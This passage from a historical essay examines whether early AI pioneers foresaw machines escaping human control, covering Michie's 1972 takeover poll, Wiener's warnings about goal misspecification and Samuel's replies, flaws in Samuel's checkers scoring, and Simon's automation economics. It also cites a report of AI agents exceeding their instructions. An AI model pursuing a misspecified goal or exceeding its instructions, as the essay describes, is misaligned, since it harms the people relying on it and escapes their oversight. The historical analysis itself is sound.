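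McCarthy attended as an expert speaker, according to Powell, who worked from the foundation's archives. The philosopher Margaret Boden wrote in a respected history that he refused to join the others because he thought it too soon to speculate, which Powell says is factually wrong. McCarthy did call it "too early to speculate", but the group he joined speculated a good deal.

Its list of risks, which Powell takes from an unpublished outline by the participant Cordell Green, is broad. The group discussed people losing their freedom as decisions passed to machines, and losing control because they could no longer understand complex systems. They also discussed computers helping "political megalomaniacs" or giving democracies new means of detection and coercion, and they feared "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". Most of these dangers come from people using machines,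 but one, that autonomous networks running a city might disregard human values, is closer to what an alarm would have been about.

They also had some ideas about countermeasures. They considered having the state monitor and control access to large databases to guard against megalomaniacs, and they proposed research on programs that could understand other programs to guard against loss of control. But the conclusion they all signed called for no action. They agreed that computing and automation were having important social consequences, but said machine intelligence needed more time to develop "to any significant degree". Powell's reading is that the group thought it too early to act, not too early to speculate. The document is an unusually clear case of people noticing a danger without warning about it, because the participants had five days in which they could have done both.

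McCarthy had reasons for waiting. In his planned speech, which Powell quotes, he argued that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better" than we do now. He thought policy on human-level machines could wait until people knew enough to build them, and that one of the first questions to put to such a machine would be how to use it. This argument has some force, since rules written in 1972 for machines nobody understood might well have been bad. But asking the machine how to use it means taking safety advice from something that may itself be unsafe. McCarthy also believed that human-level machines might take five hundred years or only five, and if he took the shorter estimate seriously, there was little time to wait.

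He did think precautions would be necessary in one case, because a system that improved itself without anyone understanding the improvements could be dangerous if people built it carelessly. This is closer to a warning than anything in Minsky's article, because it connects a particular way of building machines with a need for care. But he said it privately, to Michie, and he considered the existing attempts too primitive to be dangerous. In a memo the following year, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he still expected that machines would eventually be able to do any human intellectual task, and do it faster and more reliably.

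Michie, by contrast, kept trying. According to Powell, he asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study with the same group, although one of its members, the banker Lord Balfour, told him there was little support for the idea. He then tried to arrange another conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and failed each time for lack of money and participants. His efforts show roughly what a founder who thought the subject urgent could have done, and how little help he would have had.

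### Michie's poll

Michie also raised the danger with a wider scientific audience. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), a *Nature* article based on lectures he gave in London the previous November, mostly describes technical work on games, robots and chemistry. The last page turns to the future and reports a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence.

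One question was when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the answers from a more readable table that Firschein and colleagues published the same year:

| Adult human-level machines expected | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| In more than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 people who answered this question and puts the median at fifty years. She adds that respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected such machines in 35 years may have rounded up to fifty.

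These dates are much later than the ones the founders famously predicted. Simon had predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in 1972 only about a quarter of the field thought twenty years was enough. Grace notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than other forecasts, and that the dataset she compared the poll with had only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Most computer scientists may never have shared the founders' timetable. But the poll was taken when disappointment was already setting in, so it is weak evidence of what people expected in 1960.

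Another question was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. The respondents all worked in AI or near it, and Michie reported that about half of them considered the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". It is surprising that about half saw at least a substantial risk, because the field is supposed to have given the matter no thought in this period.

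There are several reasons to be careful with this result. Michie did not say how many people skipped the question, and those who cared about it may have been more likely to answer. One respondent may have taken "substantial" to mean a five per cent chance and another fifty. "Ultimate" sets no date, so a respondent could have been thinking of the year 2300. Not everyone who saw a risk was gloomy, since most respondents thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

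Michie did not report whether the people who expected human-level machines soon were the ones who feared a takeover. About half saw a real risk and 27 per cent expected the machines within twenty years, so possibly nobody belonged to both groups. Some overlap is more likely over fifty years, because 59 per cent expected human-level machines within that time. If the same people answered both questions, 59 per cent and a half add up to more than the whole group, so some people would have to be in both. But "about half" is imprecise, and the overlap could be very small.

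AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article gives hardly any detail about how the poll was taken, and that it is unclear whether Michie ran it himself. Powell's evidence makes it more likely that he did. She found that he gave the same questionnaire to the group at Villa Serbelloni, with one copy for the first day and another for the last. McCarthy was therefore among those Michie asked about a takeover, but we do not know his answer. Some people have also counted the poll twice. Grace found that a second survey in her dataset, listed under Firschein and Coles, was the same one.

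Even so, the poll is probably the best evidence that the danger was a common idea in the field by 1972. Apparently, many researchers ticked "substantial" on the form, at no risk to themselves, and then went back to work.

Michie went a little further in the same article. He expected ordinary computing networks to spread through a city's telephones, electricity, police, banking and hospitals, and eventually to make some of their own plans and decisions. Residents might then come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. The possible countermeasures he listed included procedures for auditing computer programs, research on programs that understand other systems, and programs to teach users.

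This is perhaps best called a cautious warning about a related danger. It is public, it names a loss of control, and it proposes precautions in advance. But Michie wrote that the danger "could" arise and that countermeasures "might" include these precautions, and he immediately turned to the benefits on "the other side of the balance sheet". He was also describing a city that has grown dependent on its computers, not a machine that works against people. Still, the founders can't be excused on the grounds that nobody in those years could have thought of any precautions, since ten men thought of several in five days.

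### What is left of Bostrom's charge

Simon and Newell contemplated machines beyond the human level in 1957, Minsky did so in 1961 and 1966, and McCarthy did by 1972. Bostrom's claim that the pioneers mostly did not is therefore wrong about the leading founders. Samuel wrote about the danger in 1960, but he denied that it existed.

Bostrom could fairly reply that he meant the pioneers as a group, and that a handful of remarks in sixteen years is not much contemplation. But Simon and Minsky, whose calm most needs explaining, had both imagined something smarter than a human being.

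Bostrom's claim that the pioneers gave safety "no lip service" is also wrong. Minsky gave it lip service in *Scientific American*, where he acknowledged the danger but didn't act on it. Bostrom is closer to the truth when he says they gave it no serious thought. Before 1970, the founders' remarks about losing control were a sentence or two each, and none of the founders developed them. I think the five days at Villa Serbelloni count as serious thought, but only one founder was there, and by then the most confident forecasts were several years old.

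The weaker charge is correct, because up to 1973 none of the five publicly asked for precautions against machines that might act against human interests. McCarthy came closest when he said privately that care was needed with a kind of system he thought nobody was close to building. Minsky published the idea of danger, so the founders' calm can't be explained just by supposing that it never crossed their minds. He and the others must have had some reason, good or bad, for thinking that the danger was unlikely, could wait, or was not theirs to deal with.

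## Did they think a programmed machine could not go against its programmers?

Samuel did give a reason in print for thinking there was no danger. He argued that a machine has no will of its own, and that anything it seems to want comes from the people who programmed it. If the other founders believed this too, they could have expected human-level machines soon and stayed calm, because they would have seen a more capable machine as just a more capable tool.

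Samuel was replying to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener lectured on the dangers of automation at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* published a version of the lecture in May 1960 and Samuel's reply that September. He had a personal stake, because Wiener's main example of a machine escaping its maker's control was a checkers program like Samuel's.

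### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) thought that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them dangerous as well as effective. He opened the paper by entirely rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People took this belief to mean that a machine would always stay under the control of its makers, who could step in at any time and change what it was doing.

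Wiener's evidence was the checkers program, which could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen and priorities he had not chosen. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He allowed that people might in principle understand any machine eventually, but this could happen long after the machine had finished its task, and he would not promise that it would happen within any given number of generations.

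Speed made this worse. A driver who notices a wall too late hits it even if the brakes work. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. People can likewise have the means to stop a machine but not know that they should. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner, who could presumably have switched it off at any time, goes bankrupt from a huge stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

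Wiener's third worry was that a machine would be given the wrong goal (goal misspecification). He thought it quite likely that learning machines would some day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, because enough of those to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener advised making certain, before starting such a machine, that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

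None of these worries requires a human-level machine. Wiener expected the brain to remain superior at some level for a long time. Friends working on machine chess told him a machine would play at master level in 10 to 25 years, but he would not give a date himself. He was much less confident than Simon about what machines would soon do, but much more worried about it.

He also weakened his case by comparing the machine to a slave. We want a slave to be intelligent and also subservient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. This comparison suggests a machine with wishes of its own, which the bottle factory doesn't have, and it was much easier for Samuel to rebut than the war game.

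### Samuel's reply

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of Samuel's answer. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote. It does not work by magic and it has no will, and apart from an infrequent malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". That is almost word for word the belief that Wiener had asked people to give up. His argument goes roughly like this:

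1. A machine only follows instructions, unless it malfunctions.
2. So anything it seems to intend is either something the programmer specified in advance, or a subsidiary intention that the machine derived from this by rules the programmer also specified.
3. The same is true when a machine rewrites its own rules or designs another machine, because somebody must first have instructed it how to proceed.
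4. All of a machine's intentions therefore come from its programmer, and it has no will of its own.
5. So it cannot go against its programmer.

Samuel needs the last step to answer Wiener's warning and not merely correct his language, but the step does not follow. An intention can "come from" the programmer because he wrote the instructions that led to it, or because he actually wanted it. Every program's behaviour comes from its programmer in the first sense, even when the program is full of mistakes, but only the second sense would make the machine safe.

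Mathematical logic, the subject of Simon and Newell's first program, gave the founders a well-known example of the difference between what someone puts into a system and what he wants from it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that the axioms on which Gottlob Frege had built arithmetic led to a contradiction. Frege had chosen every axiom and rule of inference himself, so in Samuel's sense nothing came out that he had not put in, even though he had wanted to avoid contradictions.

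The exception for malfunctions does not help Samuel's argument. If he meant hardware faults, which is the natural reading for an engineer in 1960, the exception does not apply to a computer that carries out mistaken instructions, because that computer is working properly. If he also meant mistaken instructions, the exception covers most of what Wiener was worried about.

Samuel also seems to have misunderstood why Wiener mentioned a genie in his article. Wiener was mainly interested in how literally magic grants wishes. In one of the stories he retold, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a talisman to wish for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives with £200, because the machinery has killed his son. In *God and Golem, Inc*, a book he finished in August 1963, Wiener explained that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".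 A machine that has no will and carries out its instructions exactly would do the same, so Samuel was offering as reassurance the very traits that worried Wiener.

In the same book Wiener considered the objection that the designer had built all the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. He agreed that this was true "in one sense", but said it did not mean the designer had foreseen everything the machine would do. If it did, Samuel would have easily beaten his own program. Instead he lost to it fairly consistently for a long time, until some instruction and practice put him ahead again.

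Samuel's argument is still useful. It counts against stories in which a machine suddenly decides to rebel, and it rightly places responsibility for what machines do on people. But if everything a machine does depends on what its programmer puts in, a great deal depends on the programmer getting it right, which seems to me a reason for precautions.

### How the checkers program learned

Samuel knew better than almost anybody how a program could surprise its author. He had described his own program in detail in 1959, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it might reach. It then chose its move on the basis that it would always pick the move with the best score for itself and its opponent would pick the one with the worst.

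The score was a weighted sum of features of the board. In one version Samuel used four features. The most important was piece advantage, or how many more pieces the program had than its opponent. Another was mobility, or how freely its pieces could move. Samuel fixed the weights himself, and the program improved only by storing positions it had encountered. In a more ambitious version, the program set most of the weights. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, replacing those that seemed useless.

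To adjust the weights, the program saved the score it had given a position and, one turn later, compared it with the score it got by looking ahead again. Looking ahead is more reliable than judging a position at a glance, so if the later score was lower, the first had probably been too high. The features that had raised it should then have counted for less, and those that had lowered it for more. If the later score was higher, the correction went the other way. Samuel's actual procedure was less direct, because it kept a running record for each feature over many moves.

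Suppose a much smaller program uses only mobility and control of the centre of the board, and gives each a weight of 4. The number of pieces is equal, so we can leave it out. The program has two possible moves:

| | Mobility | Centre | Score with weights 4 and 4 | Score with weights 2 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 3 | −1 | 8 | −2 |
| Move B | −1 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

With equal weights, move A scores 4 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 8 and move B scores 4, so the program plays A. One turn later it looks ahead again and gets a score of −4, which is 12 points lower. Mobility had raised the original score and the centre had lowered it, so mobility should lose weight and the centre should gain. After many such overestimates, the weights might be 2 for mobility and 8 for the centre, and the program would choose move B by a wide margin.

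The programmer told the program how to change its weights, but the new weights came from the games it had played. Nobody instructed it to prefer the centre. In Samuel's tests, the results were hard to predict even roughly. Over the first 28 games, at least twenty different features had the largest weight at one time or another. Two of them dropped from the top of the list and later returned with their signs reversed, so the program now counted former advantages as disadvantages. Samuel called the learning "quite erratic", although by the end the program was approaching the level of a better-than-average player.

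So far the example supports both men. Wiener was right that the programmer does not foresee what a learning program will do. But Samuel wanted a program that played well, and he got one. If move B really is better, the program is still doing what he wanted, even though he did not think of the move himself. To show that Samuel was wrong about control, we need a case where the program follows its instructions and produces a result he did not want.

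Samuel's paper includes a small example of a computer following its programmer's instructions but not his intentions. His program learned by playing against itself. One side, which he called Alpha, changed its weights during play, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights throughout each game and was supposed to adopt Alpha's when Alpha proved the better player. In a second series of tests, Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost four and drew six, which looked like a great improvement. But Samuel warned that the figures were not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights during some of the tests.

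### When the score is not the goal

One might hope to avoid programming errors with enough care. Samuel's problems with the score itself are more interesting, because the formula can be free of errors and still measure the wrong thing.

Two kings against one is a winning position in checkers in nearly every arrangement of the pieces. Once the program had stored all these arrangements as wins, every move led to another winning position. Only one of the moves might lead directly to victory, but they all had the same score, so nothing in the scores favored that move and the program could keep moving indefinitely without winning. Samuel wanted the program to win, but the score measured only whether it was in a winning position.

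He solved this by slightly reducing the size of a score for each move that separated it from the present position. If a win is worth 100 points and loses one point per move, a win three moves away scores 97 and a win eleven moves away scores 89, so the program heads for the nearer one. When it is losing, the same rule makes it delay. Samuel reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because he had not properly taken this "direction sense" into account. After 28 games, the version that set its own weights had still not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

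A wrong sign would do more damage. If each extra piece should add 16 points to the score but the programmer types −16 by mistake, the program will treat the loss of a piece as a gain of 16 points. Samuel noted that a program with this sign reversed would play "give-away" checkers, and that with learning it could only get better at giving pieces away. Experience would not correct the mistake, because the program uses the sign to determine which results count as improvements. Samuel understood this, and described the sign as in effect one of the instructions that define the machine's task. So a year before he replied to Wiener, he had described a machine that has no will of its own and follows its instructions, yet grows steadily more skilful at the opposite of what its programmer wants.

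The strangest case is in a footnote. The program adjusted its scoring so that its first score for a position would agree with the score it later found by looking ahead. Samuel realised that a feature unrelated to good play, such as the number of squares on the board, could achieve this. In the example above, the program scored a position at 8 and then at −4, an error of 12 points. If it had counted squares instead, it would have scored 64 both times, with no error, even though it could not tell a won game from a lost one. Samuel called this a "logical fallacy" in his argument for the method, and he prevented it by always keeping the piece advantage in the formula.

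Samuel could fairly have replied that he had found and dealt with each of these problems, but checkers made that easy. The rules settled who had won, a mistake lost only one game, and he could return the program to an earlier state by hand. He had chosen checkers partly because it had a definite goal, definite rules and at least one intermediate measure known to point toward that goal. He admitted that many economically important problems do not have definite rules.

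Wiener's war machine would have none of these advantages, since its programmers could not correct the formula by watching it lose nuclear wars. In *God and Golem*, Wiener wrote that asking for the wrong thing is most serious when nobody can tell how far a wish has come true until the end. He said he would not care to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over when he saw a tree coming. The real question between the two men is whether people would always have a modest precaution like this and time to use it, and Samuel's point about the will does not help answer it.

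Samuel also kept a good deal of control by writing the list of features himself. The alternative he described was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He thought this should eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that they were a long way off. He joked that comparing these networks to a flatworm's nervous system, as somebody had done with the digital computer, would be unfair to the worm. Today's leading AI systems are much closer to the trained network than to Samuel's list. Reports from 2026 of AI agents exceeding their instructions, such as one the testing organisation METR published in August, suggest that his claim fails for learned systems in the way Wiener feared, since people can specify every step of the training and still get behaviour that nobody intended.

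### The same answer for better machines

Samuel kept his view for at least twenty years. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, opens by calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man." The threat he had in mind may have been mainly to jobs, although the phrase sounds like another answer to Wiener. The same abstract ends by predicting that AI will reduce unemployment caused by technology.

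Samuel was clearer about control in 1964, when Burck interviewed him for *Fortune*. According to Burck, Samuel scoffed at the idea that a machine would acquire a will of its own, even if it came to modify its own rules. People would have to show it how to do so, and for that they would need to understand more than they already did. In Burck's words, not Samuel's, man as the "great originator" "will necessarily be on top". Samuel did say something close to this. He told Burck that it seems to take "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" to instruct a machine in being intelligent than to duplicate the intelligence it is supposed to simulate.

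Samuel's own program is an awkward case for this claim, since he taught it to beat him without first understanding checkers better than it did. He understood how it learned, but in 1959 he had admitted that he had been unable to define some of the ideas checkers experts use, and that apparently nobody knew enough about the game to draw up an ideal list of features.

He explained that the program had no knowledge or techniques that people could not have, and that it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This description is fair, but it ought to have worried him more. If people need years to repeat an analysis, they can hardly check it before the machine acts on it. Burck reports that two other critics, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, had raised the same problem about military computers, which might react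 too quickly for the people nominally in charge to judge.

Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain and that it might act independently of them. He thought this wildly unlikely, and he expected our control over such a machine to grow with our understanding of it. But here he was relying on an estimate of the odds, not on his earlier claim that a machine acting independently of people would be magic.

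In March 1981 Samuel returned to the subject in a letter to the mathematician P. R. Masani, who had sent him an early paper by Wiener on automatic machinery. Samuel (1981) wrote that he had found it very difficult to disagree with Wiener as much as he did and still write a satisfactory review, and several drafts of his comments survive. By then he expected far more from computers. Engineers were promising a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square, and he thought computers would soon enter many of the domains Wiener had considered closed to them. He said these developments would have made Wiener's "obsession" with the dangers of automation much worse, but he thought Wiener's fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified".

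This was reasonable enough as a judgment on the previous twenty years. No learning machine had caused a catastrophe, though hardly any had been in a position to. Samuel pointed out that people mainly used computers to store and process information, and that the automatic factory had still not fully arrived. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, the follow-up to his checkers paper, reported a new scoring method that he thought much superior to the weighted sum, but his program still could not outplay the masters. Someone who has spent years getting a machine to play decent checkers may find it hard to imagine it getting out of control.

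The 1981 comments also show why better computers did not alarm Samuel. He explained that Wiener's early paper had been fairly relaxed because Wiener believed machines would remain far simpler than brains. On that view, the only dangers were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel agreed that the gap in complexity had narrowed, but he thought that "the conclusion is still valid". His own reason for being calm was that a machine can only carry out its programmer's intentions, and that reason did not depend on how capable machines were.

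A material embodiment of our own stupidities is a rather good description of what Wiener came to fear, such as a machine that people stupidly give the wrong definition of victory and allow to fight a war. In one of the drafts, Samuel complained that people who shared Wiener's point of view were "flaying the computer for man's failings", so much of the disagreement seems to have been about who deserved the blame. Samuel was right to blame the programmer, but that would not help a country that had lost everything in such a war.

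### Did the other founders agree?

Simon and Minsky's lack of alarm is the most puzzling, so Samuel's argument would explain the most if they had believed it. But the argument depends on an idea about human beings that Simon and Newell rejected.

In 1960 Samuel wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's". He evidently expected readers to find both absurd. But Simon and Newell were basing their careers on a view very like the second. According to Burck, they argued that man is no more or less determinate than the computer, since his genes program him at birth and the rest depends on how he absorbs his experience. Simon said that their programs showed how the free behaviour of a reasonably intelligent person could be the product of "a complex but finite and determinate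 set of laws".

Anyone who thinks this cannot use Samuel's argument. If genes and upbringing program a child, the child can still grow up to defy its parents, and that defiance would follow from its programming even though the parents did not intend it. So even if laws or instructions fully determine a machine's behaviour, the machine may still not do what its makers want. Simon and Newell had every reason to see this, but Burck does not report that they applied it to controlling machines.

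They may have made a simpler assumption, that somebody would always give a machine its problems, as people did with their General Problem Solver. In 1957 Simon hoped that people would learn where they wanted to go before machines surpassed them. That hope fits this assumption, since knowing where we want to go matters most if the machines will take us there. This is only indirect evidence of what he believed about control, but it suggests that he may never have asked whether a machine could go against its programmers, rather than that he shared Samuel's answer.

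Some of what he and Newell wrote fits badly even with the simpler assumption. In a passage that Burck quotes, they imagined a very large program put into a computer over a long period by different programmers working independently. The computer would take in a rich environment and modify its own program in the light of experience, until it produced "effective surprise". They were discussing whether a machine could be creative, and they welcomed the surprise. Samuel said that a machine's intentions are those of its programmer, but it is hard to say whose intentions this machine would be carrying out, because its programmers might never have met and none of them would have written the program it ended up with.

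This explanation fits Minsky less well. In 1955 he treated the machine's criterion of success as something the experimenter supplies, which is compatible with Samuel's view. But by 1966 he was publicly asking whether we could keep control of intelligent machines at all, so he can't have thought that programming them guaranteed control. Trust in programmed goals might explain why he was calm at first, but not why he still asked for no precautions after raising the question himself.

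McCarthy had a different reason for confidence. In later writings he said that people need not give robots human-like motives. This is a sensible answer to the fear of a robot that wants power or resents taking orders. Humans have such feelings because of how they evolved, and an engineer can try to leave them out of a machine. But McCarthy's claim is weaker than Samuel's, that a machine could not have a will, because it depends on what designers choose to do. He also made it too late for it to show what he thought when he founded his laboratory. An earlier private remark, from 1972, about self-improving systems that people build carelessly shows that he did not think programmers were automatically in control.

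Leaving out human motives would not have saved the owner of the bottle factory either, since the factory ruined him just by making bottles, without ambition or resentment. In 1964 the psychologist Ulric Neisser went further and argued that the lack of human motives was itself the problem. If machines really thought as people do, he told Burck, we would have no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But a computer is "shallowly motivated" and pursues only the problem it has been given. Neisser thought this did not matter in technical work, where it is fairly easy to say what counts as success. He worried about military, moral and government decisions, in which people want many things at once and cannot easily write them all down.

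## Why did they expect the results to be good?

Samuel at least had a reason for not fearing machines, even if it was a poor one. Perhaps the other founders had no particular reason, and simply took it for granted that intelligent machines would be good for people. That could mean any of three things:

- Intelligent machines would themselves be kind.
- The people who owned the machines would use them well.
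- Solving more problems is good in itself, so machines that solve more of them must be an improvement.

A founder could hold one of these beliefs without the others. Someone who expected machines to be kind had little reason to care who owned them. A founder who relied on good owners also needed the machines to obey, which required something like Samuel's argument about programmed goals. The vaguest belief is that problem-solving is good in itself. McCorduck described it when she recalled people in the field treating more intelligence as more virtue.

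The founders wrote almost nothing to suggest that machines would be kind. McCarthy told Michie in 1972 that robots were unlikely to develop human-like goals such as freedom or power, because somebody would have to deliberately program them in. By the same reasoning, they would not develop kindness either. Minsky came closest in 1966, when he wondered whether we could keep control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". The Harvard Crimson (1968) quoted the remark under the heading "Would We Want To?" Minsky may have thought that superior beings would run things better than we do, or he may have been teasing his readers, but he gave no reason to expect that the machines would treat us well.

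### The fears that *Fortune* listed

The founders' statements about consequences depended partly on the questions people asked them. In his 1964 article, Burck sorted the public's fears about computers into three groups. Columnists and commentators worried that computers would cause more unemployment than a free economy could cope with. Others feared that computers would become so intelligent and creative that most people would be left in a humiliating, inferior position. The third fear was that the machine's neat decisions would tempt people to stop making important decisions themselves, including moral ones.

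None of these is a fear that a machine might pursue a goal that harms people. Burck began his article with the sorcerer's apprentice, who almost drowned his world, and Frankenstein's monster, who killed his creator. But when he turned these stories into modern worries, he left out the drowning and the killing and wrote only about the loss of jobs, pride and responsibility. A founder could have answered all three fears and believed that he had answered the critics.

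Burck also argued that the fear of surrendering decisions would become "academic" if computers ever broadly surpassed human brainpower, because their judgments would then be superior too. This is a clear example of the belief that more problem-solving power is good in itself. But a judgment can be superior as a way to reach a goal, such as making bottles in Wiener's factory, without being better for the people who have to live with it.

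Burck's arguments about computer owners were better. The critics David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had warned that people would hand difficult questions to computers as if they were routine. A computer might plot a new highway's route from physical factors alone, without accounting for how ugly the result would be. According to Burck, some computer people complained that this warning assumed computer owners were "vastly stupid" or wanted to destroy themselves. He thought competition would also protect businesses, since smarter rivals could easily beat a company that left its decisions to a machine.

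That is a real reason to expect owners to be careful, but only while the machine's judgment is worse than a person's. If the machine's judgment becomes better, competition discourages that care, because a company that insists on a human decision loses business to one that doesn't. Burck also thought that because critics had issued warnings, people were unlikely to overlook them. This is rather optimistic, since people can hear a warning and still ignore it.

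### Jobs and the economist's machine

The fear of unemployment had more organised advocates than the other two fears. In the spring of 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, wrote to President Johnson that automated industry would soon need so few workers that jobs could not remain the main source of income. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. Burck called such groups "offbeat" and predicted that people would remember the computer for keeping American growth going. Congress also set up a national commission on automation and economic progress in 1964.

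The dispute made economics the usual way to discuss what intelligent machines would do to society. That made sense for the machines of 1964, but an ordinary economic model assumes that a machine is capital. Somebody buys it, owns it and receives what it produces, and the worst it can do to anyone is make their labour less valuable. This assumption mattered for the more capable machines the founders were forecasting.

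Simon was well placed to join this dispute because he was an economist as well as a computer scientist. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), which reprinted his 1960 essay on the corporation, he took the radical position that computers would, in his own time, become able to do any thinking a person can do. But he was conservative about economics, and expected full employment to continue, wages to rise and everyday economic life to stay much as it was.

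These views seem to contradict each other. Part of his answer was comparative advantage, which can leave people with work even when machines are better at everything. But comparative advantage does not explain why wages would rise. For that, he argued that if interest rates stay roughly constant, the gains from better machines go mainly to workers.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a machine costs 100 units of goods, never wears out, and needs one worker to run it. Together they produce 30 units a year. Investors will build machines as long as they earn at least 10 per cent a year, so the owner gets 10 units and the worker gets 20. Then somebody invents a machine that costs the same but produces 50 units a year with one worker. If wages stayed at 20, owners would earn 30 per cent, and investors would rush to build more machines. But each machine needs a worker, and investors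 cannot increase the number of workers, so they have to bid for the existing ones. Wages rise until the worker gets 40 units and the owner gets 10 again.

In this story labour gains because it is the one thing investors cannot manufacture. Now suppose that they can buy a robot that does everything the worker did. One machine and one robot still produce 50 units a year, but no longer need a person. The wage then depends on what the robot costs:

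| Who runs the machine | Units produced a year | Return on 100 units invested | Wage a worker can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker, old machine | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| A worker, better machine | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| A robot costing 100 units | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A robot costing 25 units | 50 | 40 | 10 |

With the cheaper robot, an investor spends 125 units on the pair and gets 50 a year, a return of 40 per cent. Nobody will lend a machine to a human worker for a lower return, so the worker keeps only 10 of the 50 units. The worker still has a job, but it pays a quarter of what it did before the robot. Investors can keep building pairs without running out of workers, so the return does not fall back to 10 per cent until something else becomes scarce, such as land or energy.

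Simon's economics therefore depended on people remaining scarce, and his own forecast about technology gave a reason to doubt that they would. His argument was reasonable for the near future, because computers in 1965 were extremely expensive, and a machine that can do a job has no effect on wages if it costs far more than the person. But a program is cheap to copy once it is written, and his argument gets weaker as computers get cheaper.

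In SRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson described the view that AI is much like earlier automation and will at worst change the types of jobs, not reduce their number. He thought this view rested on "an overly conservative appraisal" of what AI could do. Having fewer jobs doesn't have to be bad news, since people who lose their wages can still live well if they own some of the machines or if the government shares out the proceeds. But their comfort then depends on politics rather than the labour market.

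A more serious problem arises if the machines control what they produce. Every unit in the table goes to a person, either as a wage or as a return on an investment. If machines used the output for their own purposes, production could rise sharply without making anybody better off. Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain by trading, but a much stronger party may still prefer to take what it wants. Simon's model could not show that machines would stay under human control, because he assumed this by treating them as property.

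In a 1966 letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon complained that people were worrying about automation when they should save their worry for real problems, among them population, poverty and the Bomb. He accepted that technology could do harm, and he had a reasoned view about which harms deserved attention. But the danger he was dismissing was mass unemployment. He had ended his 1957 talk by hoping that people would decide where they wanted to go before machines surpassed them, and his answer to the unemployment scare did nothing to settle that.

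### Asking experts what was desirable

By the early 1970s researchers were studying the social effects of AI more systematically. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, divided the field into areas and imagined products that might come from progress in each. They then ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. They also judged whether its applications and implications were possible and whether they were desirable.

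The study's question about desirability is important because it left open whether the results would be beneficial. That makes the study better evidence of how the field thought than the disputed 1970 *Life* article, which, as Muehlhauser quotes it, reported that unnamed researchers agreed an intelligent machine could "wipe out war and poverty".

But an expert who judges AI product by product can say whether a particular machine would be useful or unpleasant without considering what happens when machines in general surpass people. In their abstract, Firschein and colleagues do not list loss of control among the things the experts judged. This may be because, as they say at the start, machines were "still remote" from human-level intelligence.

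Some people in the field probably expected good results even though they had also imagined bad ones. In the 1972 poll that Michie reported, most respondents expected success to enrich human culture, as AI Impacts notes, but takeover was a real risk according to about half the answers on it.

### Newell's "Fairy Tales"

Newell explained why he was hopeful in "Fairy Tales", a short talk he gave at a party for new professorships at Carnegie Mellon University in September 1976. He called computing "the technology of enchantment". He said it showed how to apply knowledge to action and kept getting smaller and cheaper, so people could put a little intelligence into almost everything. He imagined brakes that know how to stop on wet roads, and streetlights that care about the people standing under them. He seems to have meant only that people could design the streetlights to be helpful, not that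 the machines themselves would be kind.

Newell knew that most stories about technology are gloomier than this. He discussed the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and then can't stop it, and argued that two "half-fallacies" lay behind the story. One was that technology is rigid and unthinking. To a computer scientist, he said, the broom is a program with a bug, running on a primitive system with no panic button. Early computers had been too small and expensive to adjust much to circumstances, but better ones could, and he thought a broom with enough intelligence would stop when things went wrong.

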